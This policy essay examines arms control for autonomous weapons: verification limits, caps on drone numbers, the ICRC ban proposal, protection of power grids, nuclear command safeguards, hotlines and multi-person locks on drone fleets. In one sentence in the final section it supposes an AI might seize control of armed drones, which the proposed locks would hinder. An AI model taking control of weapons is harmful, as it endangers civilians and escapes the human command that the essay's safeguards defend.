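Trump and Xi Jinping discussed human control of autonomous weapons when they met in November 2026, according to the American delegation in Geneva. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that neither government put this in writing.

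The two countries have been clearer about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. But in December 2025, the United States, Russia, Britain and France were among nine states that voted against a UN General Assembly resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems. The resolution passed with 118 votes in favour and 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Governments that accept the principle may have rejected the text because it covered command, control and communications as a whole, not just the order to launch.

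### What would a ban on machines that target people achieve?

The Red Cross proposal comes closest to addressing the danger of mass killing by drone. Set out in a working paper (ICRC, 2026), it would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and allow others to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Filling stations and power plants can serve an army but are not military by nature, so a person could still lawfully select one as a target, but software could not. Nearly all the drones that have struck Ukraine's grid flew to places that somebody had picked beforehand, so the proposal would not affect them.

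The main obstacle is verification. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear arms control relies on things inspectors can measure. A 1987 treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside but carried different warheads, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No instrument can distinguish a drone that waits for a pilot's order from one that attacks by itself, because the two may have identical parts, and an army could change the software the day after an inspection. States also guard their programs closely. Turkey insisted in September that nothing in the experts' report should require it to share source code or training data.

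Limits on the number of drones would be easier to check, although inspectors couldn't count every one. New START capped each side at 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, whereas Ukraine alone says it can make four million drones a year. Suppose inspectors could detect any hidden stock larger than 1% of that output. A cheating state could still hide 40,000 drones, enough to kill 20,000 people on Aguirre's assumption of two drones per death. But killing a million people would take two million drones, which would be very hard to conceal. A treaty might therefore help prevent a global catastrophe even if it couldn't prevent a massacre.

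Limits on range or size have a similar advantage, because an inspector can measure a drone without reading its code. But they are politically difficult, because Ukraine and Russia depend on small attack drones and would not give them up during the war. Factories that make harmless camera drones could also switch to armed ones.

Inspectors might also look for evidence after an attack. Armies could keep tamper-proof records of who chose each target and when, and hand them to investigators if civilians died. The traceability requirement that disappeared from the experts' report would have been a first step towards this, so its loss is more serious than the diplomatic language suggests. Records would make it harder for a careful army to gradually let machines choose targets, though they would not stop a government that had decided to commit genocide.

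Supporters of a ban could leave the consensus forum and negotiate through the General Assembly or on their own, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Singapore objects that a treaty without the countries that build the weapons would hardly be effective. The landmine treaty is some evidence against this, since mine use declined for years even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But in 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian invasion.

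Export controls could slow the spread of finished weapons, but they work poorly on components also found in consumer goods. Russia's V2U drones contained Nvidia computers despite years of Western sanctions. Controls on large autonomous systems sold by a few companies are more promising, because suppliers can see who is buying.

### Protecting cities and power grids

Governments can improve their air defences without inspectors or a rival's permission. Interceptor drones already stop many long-range drones at a reasonable cost. They are also less likely than missile defences to start an arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 because each feared losing its ability to retaliate, but interceptors built for slow drones cannot stop nuclear missiles. The main obstacle is that most cities have never been attacked, so their governments have little reason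 to pay for radars and crews that may sit idle for decades.

Spare grid equipment is the most direct protection against a long blackout. The United States has about 2,000 transformers of the largest type. A stock of 200 spares, a tenth of that number, would cost about $2 billion at roughly $10 million each, or about as much as 500 Patriot missiles. Compatibility and supply are bigger problems than cost. Manufacturers build most transformers to fit one site, so a spare may not work elsewhere, and 200 is about a year's world production by Pry's old estimate. Buying them quickly would take equipment from Ukraine and the Gulf, which need it now. Utilities could spread the purchases over ten years and agree on a few standard designs.

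Governments could also promise not to attack each other's power and water systems, on top of what the law requires. Such a promise would be easier to verify than a ban on autonomy, because anyone can see when a city loses power. But it would be harder to keep, because a country losing a war has a strong reason to attack its enemy's power supply, and nobody can force it to stop except by threatening to do the same.

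### Keeping a crisis from turning nuclear

A formal agreement to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would put earlier promises in writing. Inspectors could not confirm compliance, because no government will let foreigners examine its launch systems. Verification matters less here than it does for drones, since every nuclear power has its own reasons to avoid a launch it did not order. Advice from software is a harder problem, because no treaty can prescribe how sceptical a president should be of it.

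States could also agree not to attack the radars, satellites and command posts that nuclear forces depend on. India and Pakistan signed a narrower agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they still exchange lists of these sites every January. Extending such a ban to early-warning radars would be harder, because a country will be reluctant to spare a radar that also tracks its conventional weapons. Ukraine said the radars it attacked in Russia did this. The agreement would work better if its members first moved conventional military tasks from the protected systems to other equipment, which would be expensive.

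Hotlines cost less and need no verification, but they work only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Axios reports that in September 2026 the United States announced a new channel with China for incidents involving AI. It could help after a clash between uncrewed ships, when neither side may know whether the other intended it.

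Rules agreed in advance could prevent some of these calls. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on how their ships should behave near each other, and each could see whether the other complied. A modern version could set minimum distances for uncrewed vessels and say what counts as a hostile act. Fujimoto and Benz favour such confidence-building measures, which rely on openness instead of limits on weapons. The United States has also offered voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law to autonomous weapons, so this may be the one area where opponents of a treaty would cooperate.

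### Safeguards on who commands the machines

A treaty on conventional weapons would not stop a ruler from using drones against protesters, because the Geneva convention on these weapons covers armed conflict. Policing falls under human rights law, which allows officials to kill only when this is strictly necessary to protect life. Human Rights Watch reports that states raised police use of autonomous weapons at a General Assembly meeting in 2025. This is a good reason to continue talks there even if states eventually agree on a protocol in Geneva.

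Most safeguards against a coup or a hijacking would have to come from national law and engineering. American nuclear weapons have long required codes and the cooperation of more than one person, and armies could require the same for large drone fleets. Officials who answer to different institutions could each hold part of the code that arms the drones. Armies could also store batteries and explosives separately and fit a physical switch that no software can override. These measures would hinder a hacker or an AI as well as a disloyal general.

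Commanders will object that such locks delay the response to a surprise attack. This is a reasonable objection for air defences, which may have to fire within seconds and mostly shoot at machines. It is much weaker for a force able to attack thousands of people, because no army needs to do that within seconds. A ruler could still dismiss the officials who hold the codes or order engineers to remove the locks, and no foreign inspector would be there to notice. A parliament that wants such safeguards should therefore write them into law before the army buys the machines, while the army still has soldiers who can refuse to help a ruler ignore the law.
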